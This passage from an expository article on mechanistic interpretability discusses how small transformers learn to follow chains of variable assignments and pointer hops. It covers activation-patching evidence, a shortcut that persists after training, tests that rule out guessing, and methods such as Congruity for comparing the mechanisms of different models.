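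The programs used 26 variable names and ten digits, and equal numbers of them needed one, two, three and four hops. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise referred to an earlier variable, if there was one. In early experiments with simpler programs, models had learned shortcuts that avoided following the chain, such as choosing the variable on the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made the generator favour long chains, with a probability proportional to the cube of their length, so that most programs contained several long ones.

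The model resembled GPT-2 and had 12 layers, eight heads per layer, a width of 512 and 37.8 million parameters. Training made 15 passes over 450,000 programs, and the final test used 49,000 others. The model's accuracy rose in three phases.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Names a digit, with no method for choosing the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Rises sharply from 12% to 56% | Favours digits from the first two lines |
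| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99.9% | Follows chains of assignments |

In the middle phase, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Line 1 always assigns a digit, because there is no earlier variable to refer to. Tracing a long chain back also often leads to line 1, since chains that start early have more lines in which to grow. A preference for the first lines was therefore enough to raise accuracy above 50%, compared with 10% from uniform guessing.

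For the interventions, Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program with a different digit at the end of the chain. They ran the model on the original program, replaced the vector at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from the second version, and counted how often the model's top choice became the new digit.

In most programs, the digit's influence moved along the chain from one assignment to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9. It then reached the variable in the question, followed by the position where the model gives its answer. The researchers also swapped the outputs of single heads in programs whose answer came after line 2. Head 5 in layer 6 mattered most for the first hop from the digit, and head 7 in layer 7 contributed less. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 carried the second and third hops, and the one in layer 8 took part in both. Three heads in layer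 11 moved the result to the output.

In four-hop programs, however, the signal disappeared after the second assignment from the digit, so the swaps did not trace the whole path. The model also had little need for pointer doubling, since it had 12 layers for at most four hops. Its success therefore doesn't show what a model with too few layers would do.

Wu and colleagues also swapped only parts of the vectors entering layer 6, where they found 10 directions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the variable name. Swapping only the digit directions had the intended effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time.

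Even at the best layer, a linear classifier applied to the vector at the end of each line recovered only 30.87% of the values assigned to the variables, and the complete list in 8.90% of cases. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep a complete table of variable values in one vector in an easily readable form, though an MLP might still extract information that a linear classifier misses.

### The shortcut that remained

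The fully trained model still used the shortcut for line 1 that it had learned early in training. When a program had two or more hops and its answer was on line 1, the model moved the digit to the output position almost immediately, without passing it along the chain. Once the shortcut appeared, swaps that tested this route succeeded more than 80% of the time for the rest of training. The shortcut for line 2 faded as the model learned to follow chains.

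Accuracy on ordinary test programs did not show this difference, but it appeared when Wu and colleagues varied program length from 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the later mechanism builds on the heuristics instead of replacing them, and overrides them when they would give the wrong answer. The swaps clearly show that the two methods coexist in one model, but not that the model needed the heuristic to learn the general method. Training on programs in which line 1 never holds the answer would test that. The order of learning seems reliable, because six training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

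The model also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. The layers in which hops took place are too few for 13 separate steps, so the model would have to combine hops or get the answer some other way. If the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three other lines, and so very few wrong digits to choose from. A comparison with guessing among the digits in each program would show how much having so few wrong digits helps.

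### Unseen letters and unseen combinations

Back de Luca and colleagues trained k-hop models on strings made from the letters a to e and tested them on strings made from f to j. The standard transformers that were almost perfect on the familiar letters did poorly on the unfamiliar ones. The paper's positional transformers, whose attention weights depend only on position, also did poorly.

The researchers suspect that positional attention is hard to train on this task because every string requires a different route. That can't explain why the standard transformers failed, because their attention can depend on the letters.

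A more basic explanation is that the model had no useful vectors for the new letters. Training adjusts the vectors for a to e so that the attention heads can match them, but leaves those for f to j close to their random starting values. If the output layer includes the new letters, training also lowers their scores, because they were never correct answers. A model could therefore fail on new letters even if it had an exact method for familiar ones. Failure shows that the method doesn't carry over to arbitrary symbols, which is a real limitation, but it doesn't show that the model was guessing.

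Holding out combinations instead of letters avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues excluded 10% of the combinations of variables and digits from training and included them in the test. Accuracy was about the same as for the model trained on everything. In the k-hop task, researchers could leave the pair ab out of all training strings and then test the model on chains that cross it. Or they could use only four letters from an alphabet of 26 in each string and hold out some sets of four. The model would then learn a vector for every letter, and hops would still cover only three positions on average.

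Longer strings can cause a similar problem. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, so positions beyond the training length have untrained vectors. Wu and colleagues encoded the relative distance between positions, with no per-position vectors, so their tests on longer programs are easier to interpret.

### Larger alphabets

A larger alphabet makes guessing less accurate but requires longer strings. With eight letters instead of four, strings would have to grow from 99 letters to about 230 to keep roughly the same share of null answers. That is more than the models' width of 128, so the string would be harder to store.

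One way to separate these effects is to train models of width 128 and 256 on each alphabet, using strings of 230 letters throughout. Comparing the alphabets at the same width would show how much guessing contributes, and comparing the widths would show whether storage matters.

If the four-layer model solves 19% of 16-hop chains and guesses on the rest, its accuracy should fall from 39% to about 29% with eight letters and 22% with 26. If it only guesses, its accuracy should fall much closer to the chance levels of 12.5% and 4%. The comparison is imperfect because each alphabet requires a newly trained model, and longer hops may make the method harder to learn.

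### Strings on which the guess is wrong

Researchers can also keep the alphabet and select only strings on which a particular guess fails. For two hops and four letters, repeating the starting letter is right on about half of the strings, and it would score zero on a test made up of the rest.

Sanford and colleagues' two-layer model had a published error of 14% on two hops. Even if all its mistakes were on strings where repeating the starting letter fails, it would still get about 72% of those strings right. So the model must do more than repeat the starting letter, although it has one layer fewer than the construction needs.

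For 16 hops, the obvious rule to exclude is naming the most common letter in the likely part of the string, which is right about 31% of the time. If the four-layer model were right on every string where this rule is right, its accuracy on the other strings would be about 12%. If its answers were unrelated to the rule, its accuracy on those strings would stay near 39%. Like the two-chain graphs for connectivity, this kind of test can only rule out guesses that someone has thought of.

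A construction in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* gives strings that defeat a much wider range of guesses. The simplest example is `a0b1?a?`, where the final question mark leads to a and the a leads to 0. Changing the second a to b makes the answer 1, and so does swapping the 0 and the 1. Doing both makes it 0 again. A model that ignores either change gets exactly half of the four strings right.

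For 16 hops, the same construction uses 63 symbols, and the answer depends on 16 independent choices. A model that ignores even one of them can't do better than 50%, the same as guessing between 0 and 1. These strings need five distinct symbols, so the four-letter models couldn't be tested on them without retraining. They also look nothing like random strings, so a model trained only on random strings might fail because the structure is unfamiliar.

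### More than one explanation can pass

Passing every intervention test doesn't prove that a model uses a particular algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that could each do the task alone. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and their intermediate values could be matched to parts of the network in 159 ways.

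As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but using more than about four functions didn't reduce it further.

XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, while k-hop has an enormous number, so swaps on k-hop can eliminate many more candidates. In the three-layer example, two swaps are enough to distinguish pointer doubling from following one hop at a time. But a third method might make the same predictions for both swaps. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

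Conflicting explanations are a problem here because we are asking which algorithm the model uses. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's answers may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or to justify leaving a part out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

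### Backup components and unnatural activations

An intervention can also give the wrong impression of a single component. If two heads can each deliver the answer, deleting one may have no effect because the other takes over. Aswal and colleagues make this point about latent reasoning models. When they restored activations after changing the question, they therefore measured how far the model's output moved back towards the original:

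recovery = 1 − (difference after restoring the activation) / (difference before restoring it)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A recovery of 1 means that restoring the activation brings back the original output, 0 means that it has no effect, and a negative value means that it moves the output further from the original. Recovery can reveal partial effects that accuracy misses. A backup head can still hide an effect if it keeps supplying the answer to the changed question, so researchers may need to restore several components together.

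Swaps can also create combinations that no real string produces. In the three-layer example, copying the vector at position 7 leaves the model with a pointer to a d at position 5, where the string still has a c. A model may respond to such a combination through a route it doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate over these "dormant pathways", which can make an explanation appear correct when it misrepresents the usual mechanism.

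Using two strings that differ by only one letter reduces this risk, because most of the copied vector stays the same. Comparing each swap with an edit to the input that should have the same effect also helps. If the swap changes the answer as predicted but the edit does not, the model probably doesn't normally use that route.

### Comparing models instead of naming the algorithm

If many descriptions fit one model, it may be easier to check whether two models work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Its method, Congruity, estimates this equivalence without needing a description of the algorithm first.

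The method makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. It then checks whether a model's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models work in the same way, the other model's vectors should be the more similar ones about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If a model's vectors are always more similar to those of its own variant, the score is 0.

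Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that they had programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted the numbers, with 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between models that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

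They also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be Mary. Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

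Researchers could apply the same comparison to the k-hop task by programming one transformer to use pointer doubling and another to make one hop at a time, then measuring which is closer to a trained model. Low scores for both would suggest that the trained model uses a third method, but would not identify it.

Congruity is also limited because researchers need to know which components they can change safely to make the variants, and finding those already takes interventions. The similarity measure considers only linear relationships between the models' vectors. Sun and Toneva prove that similar vectors imply similar interpretations, but the guarantee becomes weak when an interpretation is so broad that very different circuits count as implementing it. For example, "follows the chain somehow" is too broad, but "doubles the pointer in every layer" is specific enough to test.
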